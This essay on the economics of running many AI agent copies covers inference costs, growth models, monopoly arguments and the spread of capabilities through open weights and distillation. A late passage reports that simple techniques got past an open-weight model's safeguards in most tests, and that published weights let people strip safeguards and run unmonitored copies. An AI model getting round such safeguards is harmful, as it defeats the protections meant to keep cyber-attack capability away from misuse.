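Customers pay more than that. Epoch AI mentions reports that Apple allows some of its software engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, which buys about 5 million tokens of output at the price Anthropic charges developers for Claude Opus 4.7. An agent that writes 35 tokens per second produces 126,000 an hour, so an hour of its work costs about $7.60. An engineer could use up the allowance by running five agents for eight hours. The same $300 buys 25 million tokens from Kimi K2.6, or $1.50 per agent-hour.

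The best models may cost more to use. Li and Bye estimate how many top-tier agents future chips could run and how much revenue those agents would bring in at current prices. Dividing the revenue by the agents' working hours gives $9 to $90 per agent-hour, depending on which ends of the two estimated ranges are used. An hour of continuous work by a frontier agent therefore probably costs between several dollars and several tens of dollars, which is in the range of human wages.

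An agent-hour is a poor match for an hour of human work, though. In an hour the agent writes the equivalent of 95,000 words, about the length of a novel. Much of this is reasoning that nobody reads, and some may come from failed attempts. The price per finished task would be a better measure, but it varies greatly with the task.

Prices exceed hardware costs partly because chips stand idle when demand is low, and partly because developers want to earn back what they spent on research and training. Martens (2025), in *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe*, notes that developers have difficulty recovering this spending when several companies offer models of similar quality. Competition then pushes prices down towards the cost of running the model, and some developers may charge even less to win customers.

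### Falling prices and rising bills

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. That price fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

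The price of a given level of performance falls fastest early on, by 66% per quarter when a model first reaches that level and by 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up. Prices also fell faster for performance on mathematics problems (16- to 19-fold per year) than on games (7- to 10-fold).

These figures track the lowest price of reaching a given score, and the cheapest model that reaches it is usually a different one each time. Running an unchanged copy of an old model gets cheaper much more slowly, as chips and their software improve. By Roodman and Bye's measure, the price of computing power has fallen a sixth as fast as the price of AI performance, so most of the saving presumably comes from better models and more efficient ways of running them.

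One reader of the article pointed out that real work also needs retries, checking and human approval, and expected the total price to fall much more slowly. Another noted that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so prices may understate what the work costs. Subsidies can hardly explain a 725-fold drop, but they could make the yearly rate of decline look faster than it is.

Total spending has still gone up. Martens attributes this to reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and to lower prices, which attract more users and more uses. Suppose an older model answered a question directly in 200 tokens, and a newer one generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning first. If the price per token falls tenfold, the answer still costs about five times as much as before. The newer model's answer may well be better, or it may address a question the older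 model could not handle.

Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the researchers' use of programming agents at the prices outside customers pay. Doubling every month would increase use 4,000-fold in a year, so this growth cannot last long. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's computing bill, including training, was $433 million for all of 2023, less than a twentieth of its bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

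### From a training cluster to a workforce

Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for every token, a third as many as training. The computation that trained a model on 40 trillion tokens could therefore run the same model for 120 trillion tokens, whatever its size. By Patel's estimate, that is as much language as 460,000 people receive by adulthood. Developers want to finish training in weeks or months, so they need a huge cluster. Afterward, that cluster can hold thousands of instances, each serving many sessions.

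Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, made an estimate of this kind in 2022, well before agents were much use. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he estimated that whoever created the first human-level AI system could use the computing power used to create it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. If 300 million copies each computed as fast as Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, they would perform about 10^31 FLOP in a year, roughly 20,000 times as much as Grok 4's training took. On that assumption, his figure corresponds to a far larger training run than any developer has disclosed.

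A benchmark called AA-AgentPerf replays recorded sessions of programming agents to measure how many a system can support at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA says the sessions alternate between reasoning and using tools. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip, compared with 1.4 for the older H200.

A cluster of 200,000 chips, the size of the one that trained Grok 4, could run 280,000 of these agents on H200s or 11.5 million on GB300s. However, the benchmark used DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware could run only 1/57 to 1/11 as many agents with top-tier models. That would be 200,000 to 1 million agents on the GB300s. Because agents can work 168 hours a week, they would work as many hours as 850,000 to 4.2 million full-time employees. The owner couldn't train models on the cluster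 while the agents were running, and developers usually want it for training their next model.

Each agent uses surprisingly little electricity. Wccftech gives 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300, or about 16 watts each, compared with 20 watts for a human brain. Forkast reports over 91,000 per megawatt when each agent needs only 20 tokens per second. These figures imply a chip uses about 940 watts, which probably excludes cooling and some other equipment. A top-tier model would need many times more power per agent.

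### How many agents the world can run

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but running the copies takes chips and power, which limit how many can work at once. According to Li and Bye, the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits chip production, so they used projected shipments to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. Those chips could run agents based on the best models for as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees work. If they ran DeepSeek V4 Pro instead, they could support about 1.9 billion agents at once. Some of the chips may not start work until after 2027, because data centres take time to build and connect to power.

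Inference capacity has been growing faster than the number of chips would suggest. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* bases its estimate on chip sales and measurements of how well each type of chip serves agents. Computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the same period. Newer chips explain most of the difference, which is consistent with the comparison between the GB300 and the H200.

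Serving many users needn't take much of this capacity. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. If each of a billion users has a model writing for ten minutes a week, an average of about a million sessions are running at any moment. With short prompts and a model like Kimi K2.6, fewer than 100 racks could serve them all, though a provider would need more for busy hours. A million agents running nonstop would write just as much, but could need more than 3,000 racks because their prompts are long.

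Most of the worry about shortages concerns agents. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with short prompts, but only 500 million with the longest ones. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they alone would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. Epoch AI estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand would nearly triple relative to supply each year, and the price of access to the best models would rise.

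By October, Li and Bye were asking whether there would be enough work for all the agents. If a fifth of the computing power in their forecast served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold annually, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because demand depends on price. If the supply of computing power exceeds demand at today's prices, providers can cut prices until more jobs are worth giving to an agent, which would mainly hurt the providers' investors.

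### A hundred agent-years in four days

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 100 years of continuous work. A mathematician working 2,000 hours a year would need about 440 years to work that many hours.

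The agents would not have needed 10,000 copies of the model. If they were as demanding as Li and Bye's top-tier agents, they could all have run on 2,000 to 10,000 GB300 chips, which is a small part of a modern training cluster. At $7.60 to $90 per agent-hour, an outside customer would have paid roughly $7 million to $80 million for the work. OpenAI's actual cost could be outside this range, because the company used its own model and did not have to pay retail prices.

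The 88 hours may also leave out some human work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished research he had done with a colleague at Anthropic, but OpenAI denies seeing the research. The result still shows how quickly a company can assemble a large expert workforce once it has trained a model. No university could recruit 10,000 mathematicians with the same specialised training at short notice for a few days' work.

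It is harder to say how much a workforce of model copies gains from its size. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that many agents working in parallel will dramatically increase what AI can do. Instances of one model all start with the same knowledge and the same gaps, so the ten-thousandth agent may add much less than the tenth.

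## Economic models of training once and running many copies

OpenAI could put 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem for four days because it had already paid to train the model they ran on. Economists studied products that are expensive to create and cheap to copy long before language models existed. Their work helps show how much a larger supply of chips is worth, which jobs justify the cost of training, and whether one company will sell most of the AI labour.

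### Books, designs and the ability to add

In their 1998 book *Information Rules*, the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian observe that information is "costly to produce but cheap to reproduce". Nearly all the cost is what they call the first-copy cost, which a publisher can't recover if a book fails. Further copies cost about the same small amount each, with no natural limit on their number. In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* (2001), Varian adds that few physical products have such a large gap between the initial cost and the cost of each further unit. Computer chips come close, since a factory costs billions of dollars and each additional chip costs a few dollars.

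In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) asked how this kind of product affects economic growth. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with a parking space. A design for a new machine is nonrival, because any number of factories can use it at the same time. Romer's example of a rival good is the ability to add. A person who can add can't be in two places at once, and "training the second person to add is as costly as training the first". The skill is also lost when the person dies. Romer later connected nonrivalry with first-copy costs. If we count the discs or sheets of paper that hold a design, the first is expensive to produce and the rest are practically free.

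Nonrival designs allow output to grow faster than inputs. Suppose engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, and a factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 drives a year. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the output without any new design work. If the company also doubles the design time and gets a 30-megabyte drive, it produces three times as much storage with twice the inputs.

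A trained model is unusual because its weights contain a skill but are as easy to copy as a design. It differs from a book, whose readers must do the work themselves, and from an ordinary program, which usually runs on a computer the customer already owns. A large model needs dozens of specialised chips, and time on those chips is rival. Shapiro and Varian's remark about unlimited copies therefore applies to the weights file but not to the work that running copies do.

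### Why twice the computation can give four times the output

Erdil and Besiroglu's essay for Epoch AI measures the advantage of training once and running many copies. *T* is the computation used to train a model and *I* the computation used to run it. The derivation is short:

1. Twice as many instances of the same model do twice as much work, so for any given *T*, output is proportional to *I*.
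2. Within limits, a developer can do the same work with less training and more running. If training shrinks by a factor of *x*, running has to grow by a factor of *x*^*c*, where *c* measures how good a substitute one is for the other.
3. Take *x* equal to *T*. The developer then gets the same output from one unit of training and *I* × *T*^*c* units of running.
4. By step 1, output at one unit of training is proportional to the running computation, so it is proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*.

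Doubling both *I* and *T* therefore multiplies output by 2^(1 + *c*). Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that *c* is around 1, in which case output would quadruple.

| Training, 10^26 FLOP | Running, 10^26 FLOP | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Romer's disk drives follow the same formula with *c* at about 0.58, because doubling the design work made each drive 1.5 times as good. Human economies have increasing returns too, because a larger population includes more inventors. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI can benefit both from invention and from copying the workers.

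Developers have several ways to trade computation between training a model and running it. They can train a small network on extra text, or on a larger model's outputs, so that it takes less computation to run. A model with less training can instead write out more intermediate steps, or produce many answers and pick the best.

Each of these trades has a limited range. According to the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula, a network half the size of a compute-optimal model can reach the same loss by training on more text, which takes 26% more training computation. A network a quarter of the size needs 4.5 times as much computation as the compute-optimal model, and below about a seventh of the size, no amount of text is enough.

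The extra training is worthwhile once the savings from running the smaller model exceed the cost of that training, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains. If the original network has 100 billion weights, replacing it with one half the size saves computation overall after about 3 trillion tokens of output. Some developers extend training much further. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) cites Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights that was trained on about 1,200 times the compute-optimal number of tokens for its size. The supply of useful text limits this strategy, so a shortage of data makes copies more expensive to run and also limits what they can learn.

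Erdil and Besiroglu reply that increasing returns don't require an unlimited trade between training and running computation. A growing company expands both together, so the trade only has to work near the company's usual ratio between them. They accept that the trade must eventually fail, because any product takes some minimum amount of computation. For example, a model needs at least about one arithmetic operation to write an original token, however much it is trained. They therefore expect increasing returns to last for some unspecified number of doublings.

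The formula measures the amount of work, but buyers may care more about its quality. A company with four times as many invoices to process benefits fully from a fourfold increase in output, but one that needs a better lawyer than the model can imitate may hardly benefit at all. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses the same trade with *c* at 1 but looks at loss and benchmark scores, which improve less with each further doubling of computation.

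### An economy that makes its own chips

Epoch AI's essay then describes a hypothetical economy in which AI systems manufacture the chips they run on, and chips are the only capital. Half the chips train models, the other half run them, and the only output is new chips. More chips allow more training, and better-trained models make more chips per hour, so growth speeds up. When *c* and the starting values for chips and training are all 1, the equations have an exact solution, with time in arbitrary units.

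| Time | Chips | Chips if growth stayed at its initial rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 399 | 4.5 |

The number of chips becomes infinite at time 3.14, which is impossible in a real economy. Erdil and Besiroglu say that many of the assumptions are unrealistic, and they use the example only to show a tendency towards accelerating growth. The example assumes that chips never wear out and that the economy never runs short of electricity, sand or land. The equations also add up all the training ever done, which assumes that developers never have to discard an old model and start again.

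If training added nothing to the value of running computation (*c* = 0), the same economy would grow at a steady rate. The acceleration therefore comes from combining copying with improvement, since copying alone adds workers without making them better.

### When another copy adds less

Erdil and Besiroglu assume that every added copy is worth as much as the last. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, disputes this assumption for AI research. In standard growth models, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from how much work it does per chip. Increasing the work per chip is like increasing the population of AI researchers, which doesn't help with tasks that none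 of them can do.

In Tadepalli's model, the tasks AI can't do limit how much copies can raise research output. At the value Tadepalli uses for how well one research task can substitute for another, AI that can do half of the tasks raises output at most about sixfold, even with infinitely many copies. If it can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. Copies are worth far more as AI becomes able to do more of the tasks, which gives developers a good reason to spend heavily on the missing skills.

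Tadepalli then asks whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without new chips or more human researchers. This requires each doubling of research effort to more than double both the amount of work AI can do and the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks. The best estimates are 1.07 doublings for the amount of work and 3.45 for the ceiling, but either could be well below 1. Development kept accelerating in 49% of simulations. The main uncertainty is how quickly developers are learning to get more from each chip. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

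Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, are more doubtful about the present. They calculate that progress would accelerate without more people or chips only if a one-point rise in a broad index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents arrived, though it has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues also list things that copies might run short of, including human judgement, chips for experiments and good data. A data shortage may be less serious than it sounds because, by one estimate, most past improvements in algorithms helped models learn more from the same data.

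Constant prices are another generous assumption. A developer that doubles its computation and quadruples its output may have to charge less to sell all of it. If the price has to halve, revenue only doubles, so the developer gets no increasing returns in revenue, although customers still get four times as much work. If the price has to fall by three quarters, the extra chips add no revenue.

### Weak links in the wider economy

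Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a similar argument to the whole economy. They treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. A builder with unlimited free architectural drawings still needs someone to lay the bricks. If AI did a set of tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

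where *s* is the share of GDP currently spent on those tasks and σ measures how easily other tasks can replace them. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, infinite free software would raise GDP by only 2%. Thinking work that people could do remotely accounts for about a third, and at Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, infinite amounts of it would raise GDP by a little under a fifth.

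These one-off gains don't include AI's effect on invention, so Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas speed up automation. If machines keep improving as quickly as they have across American business in recent decades, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. But if machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

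The low figure depends heavily on treating AI as a continuation of earlier automation, which AI optimists dispute. Jones and Tonetti also had to ask ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each year, and they call this measurement "heroic". The calculation for thinking work holds the output of all other tasks fixed, though some displaced office workers would presumably take up other jobs and increase that output. So the 2.5% figure is a reasonable estimate for slow progress, but it doesn't rule out much faster growth.

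Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Economists who take weak links seriously can still reach very different conclusions. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects the large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, because somebody still has to decide which hypothesis a fast computer should test. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Epoch AI's larger model, *GATE* (2025), includes some bottlenecks that the chip economy lacks, such as resources that can't grow with investment, but leaves out others, such as laws that might reserve certain work for human judges or lawyers.

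### Which skills are worth the training

Weak links raise the value of the tasks that AI can't do. Whether a developer will pay to teach a model one of these tasks depends on how much of that work there is. Suppose teaching the skill costs *F*, running the model costs *m* for each hour of human work it replaces, and a worker costs *w* an hour. For *H* hours of work, people cost *w* × *H* and the model costs *F* + *m* × *H*. The model becomes cheaper after *F* / (*w* − *m*) hours.

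The table uses invented but plausible figures, with a worker who costs $50 an hour and works 2,000 hours a year. The $500,000 rows show what would happen if the model needed a hundredth as much data and the cost of teaching fell in proportion.

| Cost of teaching the skill | Running cost per hour | Hours to break even | Worker-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $2 | 1.04 million | 520 |
| $500,000 | $2 | 10,400 | 5 |
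| $50 million | $30 | 2.5 million | 1,250 |
| $500,000 | $30 | 25,000 | 12.5 |

With the $50 million training cost and the $2 running cost, automating a job that employs 100,000 people recovers the cost of training in about two days. For a speciality with 50 practitioners, it takes more than ten years, by which time the job may have changed. If the model learned from a hundredth of the data, automating that speciality would recover the cost in about five weeks. Data efficiency therefore makes hardly any difference to the case for automating common office work, but it can determine whether anyone automates a rare trade or one firm's unusual accounting methods.

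Making a model cheaper to train can't help if running it costs as much as the worker it would replace. Published estimates of the cost of running frontier agents range from a few dollars to several tens of dollars an hour, so for some jobs reducing the running cost matters more than reducing the training cost.

The same arithmetic supports Patel's argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that developers can afford to train models very inefficiently. A skill that costs $50 million to train costs 5 cents per session if it is used in a billion sessions, but $50,000 per session if it is used in a thousand. Patel compares a model with a person who had to read every public project on the code-sharing site GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the person, unlike a model, could then work on only one project at a time.

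Patel expects developers to deal with common tasks first, and he takes their revenue growth as a sign that these tasks are worth an enormous amount. According to Patel, the companies then plan to automate AI research and have the automated researchers find a way for models to learn the remaining jobs from less data. The plan is partly circular, because research is full of unfamiliar problems and may require the sample efficiency it is meant to produce. It could still work if many ordinary experiments are enough to solve the problem, since models can already help with those.

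The break-even formula overstates the cost of using a model for some local tasks, because a firm can often put its handbook and a few examples into the prompt and pay nothing for training. The cost moves from *F* to *m*, since the model has to process the same material again in every session. This is worthwhile for a task that comes up ten times a year if the model can learn it from a prompt, but a skill that takes a new employee six months to learn may not fit in one.

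### Whether cheap copying leads to monopoly

The formula also assumes that the developer can charge nearly as much as a worker costs. If a rival offers the same skill, the price will fall towards the running cost. At a price of $5 an hour, a developer with running costs of $2 an hour earns $3 an hour and needs 8,300 worker-years to recover its $50 million.

*Pricing Information* (1998), a set of course slides, describes how the phone company Nynex charged $10,000 in 1986 for a New York telephone directory on a disc. Two rivals produced their own directories using Chinese workers paid $3.50 a day, and competition drove the price from $200 towards the cost of pressing another disc. According to the slides, when the first copy is expensive to produce and further copies are cheap, the only lasting market structures are one dominant company, several companies selling products different enough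 to avoid a price war, or a mixture of the two. Romer reached the related conclusion that companies need some power over prices to pay for designs, because a company that sells at the cost of one more unit earns only enough to pay for the factory and the workers.

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning may be a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Training is expensive and each answer is cheap, so the average cost of an answer falls as the number of answers grows. A popular product also collects more data from its users, which the company can use to improve the product.

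Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree, arguing in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, that training costs are small compared with the market. They put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million and mention speculation of about $1 billion for GPT-5. They compare these figures with roughly $5 billion for running OpenAI's models and revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. A company that falls slightly behind can also train a nearly equal model for far less. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which was better than GPT-4, for just over $5 million, not counting research. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. They argue that 19th-century railways would have posed little monopoly problem if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast.

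They argue that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning in specially built practice environments, so the user data a popular product collects gives it less of an advantage over its rivals. But these environments cost money to build, which adds to the fixed costs that favour large companies.

Goldstein and Salib's comparison with ping-pong balls works poorly for AI. They point out that one factory might supply the whole world until it reached full capacity, after which a rival might build the next factory as cheaply as the original owner. An AI company that runs out of capacity can rent more chips and copy its existing weights onto them, while a newcomer also has to pay for training. On the strict definition, AI looks like a natural monopoly whenever running costs are the same for everyone. With Goldstein and Salib's figures of $1 billion for training and $5 billion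 for running, one company would serve the market for $6 billion and two would need $7 billion, or 17% more. If we replace the $1 billion with the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on all its research computing in 2024, including training, the totals become $10 billion and $15 billion.

The better argument against monopoly is that the market can afford this duplication and that rivals have kept catching up. Varian argued similarly in 2001 that software companies that expect the largest seller to have the lowest costs will cut their prices to become the largest, which benefits customers. In a market growing by 40% a year, a leader can also lose its position quickly, as the makers of the word processor WordPerfect and the spreadsheet Lotus did. Varian also noted that software companies compete with their own old versions, which customers can keep using. This gives less protection to people who rent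 access to a model, since the provider can withdraw it.

Goldstein and Salib would leave the industry alone for now, even if companies gained somewhat more market power, because the prospect of temporary profits encourages innovation. That reasoning is strongest for rare skills, where a developer needs years of sales to recover the cost of training and a quick imitator could make the investment unprofitable.

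Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, examine what could go wrong if a monopoly developed. In their model, a country buys AI from a single foreign supplier, which typically charges the most that firms will pay before they go back to hiring people. The firms still replace workers, but they save little, so prices hardly fall and most of the gain goes abroad. The displaced workers move into other jobs and push down wages in those jobs. If regulators capped only the price per use or only the access fee, the supplier could raise the other. Athey and Scott Morton suggest regulating both, and helping displaced workers become productive in fields such as health care and education.

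## How capabilities have spread through open weights, distillation and theft

Goldstein and Salib's case against monopoly relies on rivals catching up with the leading AI companies. They can do this partly because they don't have to learn everything from scratch. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A company can also train its own model on the outputs of a better one, usually called distillation. Somebody might also steal a weights file. Publication and theft spread exact copies, while distillation passes on only part of the original model's abilities.

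### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

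Other measures of general ability give lags of three to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests, whose questions developers could have seen, and eight to ten months on private ones. Some developers probably tune their models to the public tests, on purpose or not, so the longer lag may be a better guide to how far open models trail on unfamiliar work.

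Governments pay most attention to cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, puts the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, that summer. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short exercises in particular skills and seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

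The dangerous ability to find and exploit software flaws autonomously spread to an open-weight model in about five months. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because it had this ability. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was strong at the same kind of work and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but a US government assessment also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

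Open-weight models catch up faster on some capabilities than on others. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the open-weight model Kimi K3 achieved the most severe kind of break-in on none of 41 tasks in July, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

### Who uses the models, and why nobody can recall them

American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, good and easy to adapt. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating three of these companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that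 each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid the developers, so sales figures don't include this kind of use.

The two committees compare the models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. A model is harder to trace than a radio mast, because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that another company buys. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, though most of the others would be easier to replace.

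A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its safeguards or withdraw a model. As AISI points out, a developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up all of these options. People can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines where nobody can monitor them. Users also benefit, since no supplier can change or discontinue a model they depend on, and their data can stay on their own computers.

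A government can cut off access to a closed model after its release, as the US did in June 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department lifted the restrictions after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return on 1 July. Customers lost the models for nearly three weeks because they had only a connection to servers running them, not the weights. A similar order to Moonshot could stop it from offering Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers, but would not affect the copies that other people have downloaded.

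That same month, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting closed models had little point when open ones were so close behind. But even a few months' delay can be useful. The organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

### Learning from another model's outputs

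Distillation takes little compute because finding a solution takes far more work than copying one. A model may need a thousand attempts to learn to solve a hard mathematics problem through reinforcement learning. Another developer can then give the trained model the same problem and get a solution with every step written out. The second developer's model learns by predicting that solution one token at a time, as in pretraining, and doesn't have to repeat the failed attempts.

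In the strict sense, distillation means training a model, the student, on the probabilities that a stronger model, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. The student also learns which other tokens were nearly as likely. Outsiders usually get only the teacher's text, but a fairly small amount of it can be enough to pass on a skill. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens, in 800,000 examples, to pass on the reasoning skills of its R1 model to smaller models. That is a ten-thousandth of a 40-trillion-token corpus. The smaller models had already been pretrained, so distillation added a skill but did not remove the need for a large pretraining corpus.

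The table shows how much of R1's skill student models of different sizes retained. AIME is a contest for strong secondary-school students, MATH is a collection of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of science questions on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
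| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's skill on MATH but scored only nine points above random guessing on the science questions, which require more factual knowledge. A good score on one benchmark can greatly overstate how much a student has learned.

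Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, MiniMax would have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train its student models. At $300 per 5 million tokens, the rate used earlier for Claude Opus 4.7, those tokens would cost about $6 million. Anthropic spent nearly 700 times that on research computing in 2025.

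In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. The House Homeland Security Committee says that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect model outputs for distillation.

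People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed US official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Moonshot AI says K3's gains came mainly from its own changes to the architecture, and a Chinese columnist notes that K3.1 Pro still improved after American companies had strengthened their defences. Neither is strong evidence against distillation, because a model with an original design can still train on someone else's outputs, and outputs collected before the defences went up remain usable.

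Some researchers look for signs of distillation by checking whether one model's writing contains words that another uses unusually often. This evidence suggests that DeepSeek switched at some point from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. But Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on data from DeepSeek, and it isn't sure how much weight to give such evidence.

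### Does quick catching up show that data matters most?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that training settings and the fine details of architecture are not responsible for most AI progress. A follower can get data from a leading company by asking its model questions, but can't extract those details this way. If most of the progress depended on them, he reasons, followers would be further behind than they are.

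GLM-5.3 fits his view quite well. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that, with the same base model as before, "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows pretraining. Z.ai added new data and practice environments and got a large improvement without a new architecture. But the extra training also took computation, and it may not have used outputs from anyone else's models.

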